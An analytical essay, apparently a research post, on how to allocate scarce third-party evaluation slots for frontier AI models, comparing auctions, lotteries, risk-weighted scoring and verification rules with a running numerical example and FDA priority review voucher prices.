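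Early voucher prices ran from $67.5 million in fiscal 2014 to $350 million in fiscal 2015. RAPS's *Researchers Urge Caution on Expanding Priority Review* reports that Ridley and his co-author Stephane Régnier took the variation as a sign that companies were unsure of the market price. From February 2017 the range narrowed to between $80 million and $130 million, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Value of Priority Review Vouchers* (2020).

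Then Congress let the rare childhood disease programme, the main source of vouchers, lapse at the end of 2024. BioSpace's *Priority Review Vouchers by the Numbers* reported that the price of a voucher jumped to $150 million and attributed the rise to the lapse. Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising* covered the next increase, in June 2025. In January 2026 Jazz Pharmaceuticals disclosed a $200 million sale, which BioSpace's *Jazz Sells Priority Review Voucher for $200M as Program's Renewal Languishes* called the highest price in almost a decade.

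Priority review vouchers still sold for $180 million to $205 million after Congress renewed the programme in early 2026 (Lerner, Shehan and Porco, *Congress Reauthorizes Pediatric Priority Review Voucher Program in FY2026 Budget*, 2026). If fear of a shortage had caused the rise, prices should have dropped once the shortage looked likely to end. Fierce Pharma reported a sale at $205 million that February and one at $180 million in April. Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell at $195 million in June (RTTNews, *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*), and Egetis Therapeutics announced a sale at $190 million in the autumn. BioNTech paid $205 million in November to speed up the review of a cancer drug it did not name (trend, *BioNTech zahlt 205 Mio. Dollar für US-Zulassungsprüfung*, 2026).

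New vouchers may be reaching the market too slowly to affect prices yet, or drug companies may now gain more from a few months' head start. The prices fit either explanation, and they contain no information about whether the drugs are safe.

The published prices may also be unrepresentative. Ridley told Brennan (2017), in *As Transparency on Priority Review Vouchers Fades, Prices Level Off*, that small listed companies must report their sales because the sums matter to their investors, while private companies and very large ones need to report little. A large buyer might therefore prefer a private seller and even pay it a premium. If so, some of the highest prices are never published. PRV Watch (2025), a public tracker, counts 13 sales with no disclosed price. A frontier developer that spent $6 million on a slot would probably have no duty to tell its investors either, so outsiders would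 depend on the auctioneer for the price.

### Would a high price create more evaluators?

The price is most useful as a guide to how much developers want additional slots. With one slot for sale, the price is B's bid of 6 million dollars, which is what a second slot would be worth to developers, because B would get it. If staffing a slot costs 2 million, a second is worth adding. With two slots for sale, the price would be C's 4 million, so a third is worth adding too. With three, the price would be D's 1 million, which is less than the cost of staffing a fourth. A funder that followed the price would stop at three and leave out D's evaluation, which would do the public the most good.

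A funder that wanted all four slots could not simply buy them. Little of a high price may reach the people who do the work, as the FDA's priority review vouchers show. A buyer pays around $200 million for faster review, but the FDA's fee for using a voucher was only $2,482,446 in fiscal 2025. *Fee Rate Announced for Using a Priority Review Voucher* (Lachman Consultants, 2025) reports that the fee is $519,974 lower in fiscal 2026. The fee is about 1% of the resale price, and it doesn't rise when vouchers become more expensive because the FDA bases it on its own review costs.

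The fee exists because moving one drug to the front of the queue could slow the others. In an example on Ridley's page, an agency can request an extra $10 million for staff because it can count on four vouchers a year. The example depends on steady use, since an agency can't hire permanent reviewers because of one busy year. Pink Sheet's *Treat and Trade* mentions that the FDA teams doing the faster reviews had strong reservations about the programme.

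The voucher's price is meant to draw money into drug development, and it probably has drawn some. A fund put $10 million into finishing moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that its manufacturer had shelved. The head of the non-profit developer said that the debate over the investment's risks eased only after two voucher sales had confirmed the vouchers' market value. *A rare opportunity* (Everson, 2026) reports that investment in rare-disease companies has increased since Congress renewed the programme. The broader evidence is weaker, because the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found only a few studies of the vouchers by 2020, and those found little or no effect on drug development.

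Published slot prices could reassure investors in new evaluation companies in the same way. But extra income would be slow to help an established evaluator such as METR, which says it is short of people more than money. Suppose an evaluator with 30 experienced staff takes on ten trainees, and each trainee uses a fifth of an experienced person's time for a year. The evaluator loses the work of two people, about 7% of its capacity, before it gains ten. During that year it would sell fewer slots and prices would probably rise, even though high prices should encourage this kind of hiring.

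It could also spend the money on hiring from another evaluator, but that would shift slots between the two without increasing the total. Hiring from developers would add outside capacity but take staff from the developers' own safety teams. A funder that wants more evaluators in total should probably pay for training directly, and use prices mainly to check whether demand has lasted long enough to justify the training.

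### What the auctioneer should publish

The auctioneer could publish nothing, the price alone, or every bid after a delay.

| Policy | What outsiders learn in the running example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At most, that A won | Nobody outside can check how much demand there is |
| Price alone | A won and paid 6 million dollars | One noisy figure, which may expose the runner-up |
| All bids after a delay | The bids were 9, 6, 4 and 1 million dollars | Developers may bid with future readers in mind |

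Keeping the final price secret protects bidders best, but an evaluator seeking public money to expand could then claim strong demand without having to prove it.

Publishing the price can reveal what a particular losing developer bid. If outsiders know that only A and B took part and that A won, they know the price is B's bid. With three known bidders, it could be either loser's bid. Publishing the number of bidders without their names helps outsiders interpret the price and exposes less, although there are so few frontier developers that people would guess who took part.

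The full list of bids is much more useful to a funder than the final price, because it would show that a third slot is worth 4 million dollars and a fourth only 1 million. But developers that expect outsiders to read their bids have reasons to distort them. Waiting two years to publish the bids would only reduce the problem. A newer model will probably have replaced the old one by then, but customers may still judge the company by its old bids.

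Visible bids also help bidders collude. Klemperer (2002) describes how, in ascending auctions of several items, companies can use early bids to signal who should win what, then stop pushing up prices. In a sealed auction, B could not signal this way, but a published list of bids would let A check afterwards that B had kept a promise to bid low.

The winner's bid is the most harmful figure to release, because it would invite headlines like New Zealand's and show future sellers how much more A might have paid. A reasonable compromise would be to announce the reserve in advance, publish the average price of the last three sales instead of each one, and release the losing bids without names after two years. Averaging would make a single runner-up harder to identify and cut the standard deviation in the four-bidder example from $2 million to about $1.2 million. This is a judgement call, since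 nobody has tried these rules on a comparable sale.

### What repeated auctions would teach

Holding auctions regularly would give uncertain developers some of the guidance they lack in a single sealed auction. A newcomer that doesn't know how customers treat an evaluator's reports could at least see what slots had sold for over the past year. Those prices would become outdated whenever the evaluator made its tests stricter or a new law changed the value of a clean report.

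Repeating the auction would also change the bids. Suppose the seller holds two auctions a few weeks apart, each developer can win only one slot, and a slot is worth the same in either auction. Developers should still bid their values in the second auction, but they should bid less than that in the first, because a loser gets another chance after the strongest rival has left.

With four developers and values spread evenly from zero, each developer's equilibrium bid in the first auction is two-thirds of its value. If a developer with value *v* ties for the highest bid and waits, it faces two rivals with values below *v*, and the higher of those values averages 2*v*/3. It therefore expects to pay 2*v*/3 in the next auction and has no reason to pay more now.

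In the running example, A bids 6 million dollars in the first auction, B 4 million, C 2.67 million and D 0.67 million. A wins and pays B's bid of 4 million. B then wins the second auction and also pays 4 million, which is C's bid in that auction. An outsider who assumed the first price was the runner-up's value would conclude that B values a slot at 4 million, when B values it at 6 million. Developers with a release date to meet would shade their bids less, because a later slot is worth less to them. If a slot in the second auction were worth half as much, they would bid five-sixths of their value in the first, rather than two-thirds.

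In practice, prices for similar items don't always stay level. McAfee describes a 1981 auction in which RCA sold the use of seven similar satellite transponders one after another. The first went for $14.4 million, the sixth for $10.7 million and the seventh for $11.2 million. The first buyer sued, and the Federal Communications Commission cancelled the results. If slot prices fell like that over two years, a funder might cut its training budget even though demand hadn't changed.

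The limit of one win every six months could by itself cause the price to drop. Suppose auctions take place every three months and every bidder bids its value. A wins the first and pays B's bid of 6 million dollars. A sits out the second, so B wins and pays C's bid of 4 million. B sits out the third, so A wins and also pays 4 million. A and B keep alternating at that price, and C and D never get a slot.

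If the seller raised each reserve to the last price, B would have a reason to hold that price down. B expects to lose to A now and win the next auction for 4 million, but bidding 6 million now would raise the next reserve to 6 million and leave B with no gain. Bidding 4 million keeps the next reserve at 4 million, and B loses nothing by doing so as long as A was going to win anyway. The seller can avoid this by basing the reserve on its staffing costs and announcing it a year or more ahead.

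## Other rules for assigning slots, compared on the same example

In the original setting of the running example, the second-price auction picks the developer whose evaluation benefits the public least, so any other rule, including a random draw, does at least as well. A wins, and evaluating it has an expected public benefit of $16 million, compared with $144 million for D. It is harder to judge how much the organiser has to know about risk under each rule and how easily developers could manipulate the result.

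The table covers one slot in the original setting, with the same invented figures. It leaves out private negotiation, the method used today, because the outcome of a negotiation depends on who already works with whom.

| Rule | Expected public benefit ($ million) | What the organiser must know | Main way to manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 16 | Nothing about risk | Agreeing not to compete |
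| Ascending clock auction | 16 | Nothing about risk | Signalling during the bidding |
| Lottery | 80 | Who is eligible | Entering twice |
| Risk triggers with some random checks | 112 | A visible sign of risk | Staying just below the trigger |
| Checking the riskiest claim | 139 after the cost of the check | The likely range of risks and the cost of a check | Fooling the check |
| Risk-weighted auction | 144 | A rough ranking by risk | Influencing one's own points |
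| Assignment by known risk | 144 | Every fault probability | Hiding evidence of risk |

### Drawing lots

A lottery gives each of the four developers a 25% chance, so the public benefit averages $80 million. The organiser needs only a list of eligible developers. It produces no bids for outsiders to read, and a developer can improve its chances only by entering twice, perhaps through a subsidiary.

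The organiser would have to ban resale. If D won the slot, D could sell it to A at any price between $1 million and $9 million, and both would gain. If every such sale went through, A would always end up with the slot and the public benefit would fall back to $16 million. Pancs (2021), in *A Vaccine Auction*, objects to random assignment followed by trading for a different reason, which is that buyers and sellers who don't know each other's values sometimes fail to agree on a sale that would benefit both. With evaluation slots, the public would be better off if those sales failed.

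An organiser with some idea of the risks could give riskier developers more tickets. If tickets were proportional to fault probability, the chances would be 5% for A, 20% for B, 30% for C and 45% for D, and the average benefit would rise to about $107 million. Every developer would still have some chance of being evaluated, which matters if the organiser has misjudged one of them. But a developer with a fault probability above 0.4 would turn down even a free slot, so any lottery that relies on volunteers misses the riskiest models.

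### Adding points for risk

A risk-weighted auction adds points to each developer's bid for the public benefit of evaluating that developer, and the highest total score wins. Suppose the organiser gives 0 points to A and B, 4 to C and 9 to D, with each point worth a million dollars.

| Developer | Bid | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 10 |

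D wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. This is the highest rival score minus D's own points, or 9 − 9 = 0.

Truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy as long as a developer can't influence its own points. If the highest rival score is *M*, a developer with *p* points wins when its bid exceeds *M* − *p*, and pays *M* − *p*. Its bid affects neither *M* nor *p*, so the proof for the ordinary auction still works, with *M* − *p* in place of the highest rival bid.

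The rule fails if developers can influence their points. If the organiser relies on what developers report, A can claim to be as risky as D and get 9 points. A then scores 18, beats D's 10 and pays 10 − 9 = 1 million dollars for a slot worth 9 million to it. The organiser should therefore base points on things that are hard to fake, such as how much computing power went into a model or how many people use it. Even then, developers would have a reason to lobby over the formula, because each extra point saves the winner up to a million dollars. If the points were public, some developers might lobby for fewer, since customers could read a high number as a warning.

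The organiser doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm. If points equal a fixed share of each developer's expected public benefit, D wins once the share exceeds 6.25%, the same threshold as for liability. Awarding too few points can raise the price without changing the winner. If D received 7 points instead of 9, A would still win, but it would pay C's score of 8 million instead of B's bid of 6 million.

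With the full public benefits as points, the scores would be 25, 70, 100 and 145. D would win at a price of 100 − 144 = −44, so the organiser would have to pay D $44 million. The second-price rule charges a winner for what others lose when it wins. Here others gain, because evaluating D is worth $144 million to the public, while evaluating C would be worth $100 million to C and the public together. The rule pays D the difference. Few evaluators could afford this, and a developer that expected to be paid for having a risky model would have less reason to make it safer.

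A simple fix is to refuse negative prices. D still wins and pays nothing, and truthful bidding is still best. Paying the winner matters only for developers that would rather not be evaluated. With a fault probability of 0.5, a developer would value the slot at −2.5 million dollars, but evaluating its model would be worth 200 million to the public. If the organiser accepted negative bids, this developer would beat D and receive 200 − 145 = 55 million dollars for accepting an evaluation that cost it 2.5 million, so requiring the evaluation by law would be much cheaper.

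*Letting a public agency bid.* Pancs proposed an auction in which employers, insurers and health services could bid for other people's vaccinations. The person with the largest total bid would go first, and each bidder would pay for the loss its bids caused others. In the running example, a public agency could bid 16, 64, 96 and 144 million dollars for the four evaluations. The totals would again be 25, 70, 100 and 145, so D would win.

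The payments are very different, though. D pays nothing, because the agency's bid alone would have won D the slot. The agency pays 8 million dollars, because without its bids the slot would have gone to A, which values it at 9 million, instead of D, which values it at 1 million. The seller collects 8 million instead of paying out 44 million because the agency can buy an evaluation of D whether or not D bids. As Pancs acknowledges, people who don't want the vaccine can end up worse off under his rule, so they would need a subsidy or a legal obligation to take part. The same is true of developers that don't want an evaluation.

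Allowing bids on others' behalf also makes collusion possible. Suppose A and one of its investors each bid $200 million for A's evaluation. With the agency's $16 million, A's total is $416 million. If either withdrew its bid, A would still win with $216 million, so neither has to pay anything. The organiser could prevent this by accepting outside bids only from the public agency.

### An ascending clock auction

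Ausubel designed an ascending auction for several identical items that gives the same result as a sealed-bid Vickrey auction when values are private. The seller raises the price steadily, and each bidder reports how many items it wants at that price. As soon as a bidder's rivals want so few items that the bidder is certain to get one, it wins that item at the current price. Ausubel calls this *clinching*, a term from sports.

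The earlier example has two slots. A values a first slot at $9 million and a second at $5 million, while B values them at $6 million and $2 million. C and D each want only one slot, which C values at $4 million and D at $1 million.

| Price ($ million) | A wants | B wants | C wants | D wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | The price rises |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | D leaves |
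| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B gives up on a second slot |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | C leaves, and A clinches a slot for 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A gives up on a second slot, and B gets one for 5 |

When C leaves, A's only remaining rival wants one of the two slots, so A must get the other. B has to wait, because A still wants both. The winners and payments are the same as under sealed Vickrey bids, but B can see why it paid more than A. The public benefit is also the same, since the clock does not make bids reflect public harm.

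The clock auction also helps bidders with limited cash. Suppose A valued its second slot at 7 million and had 11 million to spend. To win both slots by sealed bid, A would have to bid more than B's 6 million for each, and the total of more than 12 million could exceed its budget. In the clock auction, A would clinch one slot at 4 million and the other at 6 million, paying 10 million in total.

In experiments by Kagel and colleagues that Ausubel cites, people bid closer to their values when the price rose than when they submitted sealed bids, as they do with a single slot. But the participants bid against computers, so the experiments couldn't show whether people would collude.

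**Secrecy.** The clock hides how much more A would have paid, but anyone watching would learn that D left at 1 million dollars and C at 4 million. A sealed auction need only reveal the final prices. Ausubel's alternative tells bidders only whether the auction is still open, which makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy. If bidders can see each other's requests, truthful bidding is still an equilibrium, but another strategy could occasionally do better because a rival might react to what it sees. However, hiding the requests also removes most of the information that makes an ascending auction useful to uncertain developers.

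**Collusion.** Suppose A and B are the only bidders. If they bid truthfully, A pays 2 million dollars and B pays 5 million. If each asks for only one slot from the start, the auction ends immediately and they pay nothing, or the reserve price if there is one. Bidders could try the same in a sealed-bid auction, but neither could check that the other was cooperating until it was too late to respond.

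Mobile phone companies did something similar in Germany in October 1999, in a different kind of ascending auction with ten almost identical licences. According to Ausubel, Mannesmann opened by bidding 36.36 million marks per megahertz for five of them and 40 million for the other five. The minimum increase was 10%, which would take the lower bids to almost exactly 40 million. T-Mobil bid 40.01 million for the five cheaper licences and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid again, so each company won five licences.

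Ascending auctions can also scare off weaker bidders, who know that a stronger rival can always top their bids. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, describes the Swiss sale of four mobile licences in 2000. At least one company hired bidding consultants, then gave up after learning how little chance it had of winning under that format. The government also allowed last-minute joint bids, and the field shrank from nine bidders to four in the week before the sale. The licences brought in 20 euros per person, compared with 650 in Britain.

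Klemperer favours a hybrid in which the price rises until there is one more bidder than there are items, and the remaining bidders then make sealed offers. With one slot, the price would stop rising at 4 million dollars, and A and B would each submit a final sealed bid. The winner would pay its own bid, so B would have some chance of beating A, but truthful bidding would no longer be best.

His argument is a weaker case for a sealed second-price auction, because he compares ascending auctions with first-price ones, and second-price auctions are also vulnerable to bidding rings. *The vulnerability of auctions to bidder collusion* (2009) shows that details such as how bidders register and what they learn during the auction can completely block some kinds of collusion or accidentally help them. Still, in the experiments of *Bidding behavior in multi unit auctions* (2016), sealed formats raised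 more revenue than open ones, and the choice between sealed and open affected revenue much more than the pricing rule did. For a handful of developers that meet regularly, a clock auction with hidden requests seems safer than one everybody can watch.

### Asking developers and checking their answers

All four developers in the example want a free slot, so they would exaggerate how risky their models are if a public body asked them and didn't check their answers.

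Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, worked out the best rule for an organiser that can't charge for an item but can pay to check what someone says. They had in mind decisions such as which researcher should get a grant or which town should get a hospital. Applied to evaluation slots, their rule works like this:

- The organiser chooses a *favoured* developer and a threshold in advance.
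- Each developer reports how much the public would gain from evaluating it. The organiser subtracts the cost of checking that developer's report.
- If every developer except the favoured one falls below the threshold, the favoured developer gets the slot without a check.
- Otherwise, the organiser checks the developer with the highest net figure and gives it the slot if the report was true. A developer caught lying gets nothing.

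Exaggerating doesn't help, because a developer that wins by exaggerating always faces a check. The favoured developer can't gain by lying either, because its report only matters when another developer's claim exceeds the threshold, and then the highest claim gets checked, whoever made it.

To set the threshold, the organiser compares giving the slot to the favoured developer without a check with checking the best claim. Let *c* be the cost of a check and *F*(*x*) the probability that the public benefit of evaluating the favoured developer is below *x*. The threshold is *t*\* − *c*, where *t*\* is the number for which the area under *F* from 0 to *t*\* equals *c*.

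Suppose the organiser knows only that each developer's public benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to $160 million, and that a check costs $5 million. Setting the area, *t*\*²/320, equal to 5 gives a *t*\* of 40 and a threshold of 35. The net figures for A, B, C and D are 11, 59, 91 and 139. Whichever developer is favoured, at least one of the others exceeds 35, so the organiser checks D, which has the highest figure, confirms its report and gives it the slot. The public gains $139 million after paying for the check.

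With checks this cheap, having a favoured developer saves only about $30,000 compared with always checking the highest claim, averaged over all possible risks. If a check cost $45 million, the rule would produce an average net benefit of about $91 million, compared with $83 million from always checking. If a check cost $80 million, the organiser would never check anyone, and the average benefit would be $80 million, the same as in a lottery.

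The rule fits evaluation slots less well than it fits research grants. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that everyone wants the item, because losing it is the only punishment for lying. A developer with a fault probability above 0.4 would report a low risk to avoid evaluation, and the organiser never checks low reports. D would gain only $1 million from the slot, so it might also understate its risk if an honest answer would hurt its reputation.

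The rule also assumes that a check reveals the exact truth. To learn how likely evaluators are to find a fault, the organiser may have to begin an evaluation, which takes the staff time it is trying to save. Reading a developer's internal test results and interviewing its staff would take less time but be less reliable. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, found that getting people to report their own performance truthfully becomes much harder when checks are noisy.

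If developers are otherwise alike, the organiser should favour the one that is most expensive to check, because it will have to check the favoured developer least often. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat the cost of checking as fixed, but a developer could raise it by keeping poor records or restricting access to staff. Being favoured never hurts a developer, so an organiser that followed the rule too literally could reward this secrecy.

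### Risk triggers and random checks

The organiser could instead look for signs of risk that don't depend on what developers say. It might evaluate a model when that model uses far more computing power than earlier ones, gains access to new tools or is involved in a serious incident.

Suppose the trigger correctly picks out the developers with fault probabilities above 0.2, which are C and D. Drawing lots between them would give an average public benefit of $120 million. Auctioning the slot between them would give only $96 million, because C, the safer of the two, would still outbid D.

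Developers that want to avoid an evaluation can try to stay just below the trigger. The organiser can discourage this by choosing from C and D 80% of the time and from all four developers the other 20%. The average benefit falls to $112 million, but A and B each have a 5% chance of an evaluation, as would D if it stayed below the trigger.

That chance does little to deter evasion without a penalty. If D's fault probability were 0.5, an evaluation would cost it $2.5 million. Evading the trigger would cut its chance of being evaluated from 45% to 5% and save it $1 million on average. If a random evaluation always exposed the evasion, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make evasion unprofitable. The largest penalty in Illinois's audit law is $3 million.

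*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) provides the closest theory. In its model, people compete for a prize by making claims about themselves, and the winner faces a limited penalty if their claim turns out to be false. With many competitors, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then draws the winner at random. With only a few competitors, the highest claim wins, but the organiser limits how high or low a claim can be.

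There are few frontier developers, so the version with limited claims is more relevant. If claims had to lie between 0.1 and 0.3, A would count as 0.1 and D as 0.3, and D would still win. The evaluation would then check D's claim at no extra cost, but it would be a poor check because it shows only whether evaluators found a fault, not how likely they were to find one. If D truthfully claimed 0.3 or more, the evaluators would still find nothing 64% of the time, and fining D for that would punish an honest report.

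### An auction of safety spending

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), the closest published proposal for AI regulation, uses an auction to make developers compete over how much they spend on making their models meet the rules, rather than to assign evaluation slots. It is an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder bears the cost of its bid whether it wins or loses. The bid is the money a developer has already spent on compliance, so nobody collects it.

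The regulator sets a minimum compliance score. It tests every model that developers submit and bars any that fall short. Then it pairs the passing models at random and gives a bonus to the developer of the better one in each pair. The bonus could be a tax credit or faster permission to deploy.

The proposal's two main assumptions are that more compliance always costs more, and that developers and the regulator test models on data from the same source, so developers can predict their scores. The proposal also reduces compliance to a single number and assumes that developers know the general spread of their rivals' values.

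In equilibrium, a developer that values the bonus at *v* spends

*p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p* is the cost of reaching the minimum score and *F*(*v*) is the chance that a rival values the bonus at less than *v*. Suppose these values are spread evenly between 0 and $10 million. A developer that values the bonus at $8 million beats a random rival 80% of the time, so it spends 6.4 − 3.2 = $3.2 million more than the minimum. Without a bonus, it would spend only the minimum.

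Bornstein and colleagues report gains of 20% in compliance, measured by how much developers spend, and 15% in participation, compared with a minimum standard that offers no bonus. Developers take part more often because the regulator is giving them something extra. Both figures come from calculations with two assumed distributions of values, not from the behavior of real companies. The participation gain almost disappears when compliance is very cheap or very expensive.

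They did test one assumption on real models, namely that better compliance costs more. They trained image classifiers to recognise gender, and as they raised the share of training images from a minority racial group from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption, at least where the cost is collecting more balanced data. It is much less clear that more spending reliably makes a frontier model less likely to deceive its users.

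An auction of slots rations scarce evaluations, while Bornstein and colleagues' rule requires the regulator to evaluate every model accurately enough to rank any two of them. They leave the details for future work. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model that fails on one sample of test data may pass on another, so luck could decide many close comparisons. Evaluators are already short of staff, and Bornstein and colleagues' rule would make the shortage worse.

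On the other hand, the money developers spend, including the losers' money, goes directly into compliance, whereas a slot auction only moves money from the winner to the seller. Combining the two by offering an early evaluation slot as the bonus would give the slot to the developer with the better compliance score, whose model probably needs an outside evaluation less.

### Reserving most slots for risk

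An organiser with several slots can assign most of them by risk and auction the rest. Suppose it has three slots and allows one per developer.

| Rule | Developers evaluated | Total public benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Auction all three | A, B and C | 176 |
| Draw lots for all three | Any three | 240 on average |
| Assign two by risk and auction one | D, C and A | 256 |
| Assign all three by risk | D, C and B | 304 |

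Auctioning the third slot means evaluating A instead of B, which costs the public $48 million. In return, A pays B's bid of $6 million, enough to fund a fourth slot for B. Evaluating all four developers would raise the total benefit to $320 million, but the organiser might not find the staff in time. If it can't, it should assign all three slots by risk.

The hybrid also needs risk assessments that are better than guesswork. If the organiser assigned the first two slots at random and auctioned the third, the total benefit would average about $205 million, which is less than the average from a lottery for all three. An organiser with little confidence in its risk estimates should therefore draw lots for all three slots.

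The organiser should announce the risk-based assignments before bidding opens. Otherwise, a developer with an even chance of being assigned a free slot later would bid only half of what a slot is worth to it. The organiser should also make clear that buying a slot for one model doesn't protect the developer's next model from a risk-based evaluation.

Keeping one slot for a random draw would help the organiser learn whether the auction was picking the right developers. In the running example, evaluators would find a serious fault 4% of the time in A's model, but 20% of the time in a model chosen at random. If auction winners had as many faults as random picks, the organiser could auction a larger share of its slots. But even a gap as large as the one between 4% and 20% would take about 30 evaluations of auction winners and 30 of random picks to show up clearly, which is several years' work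 for an evaluator that can staff only a few slots a year.
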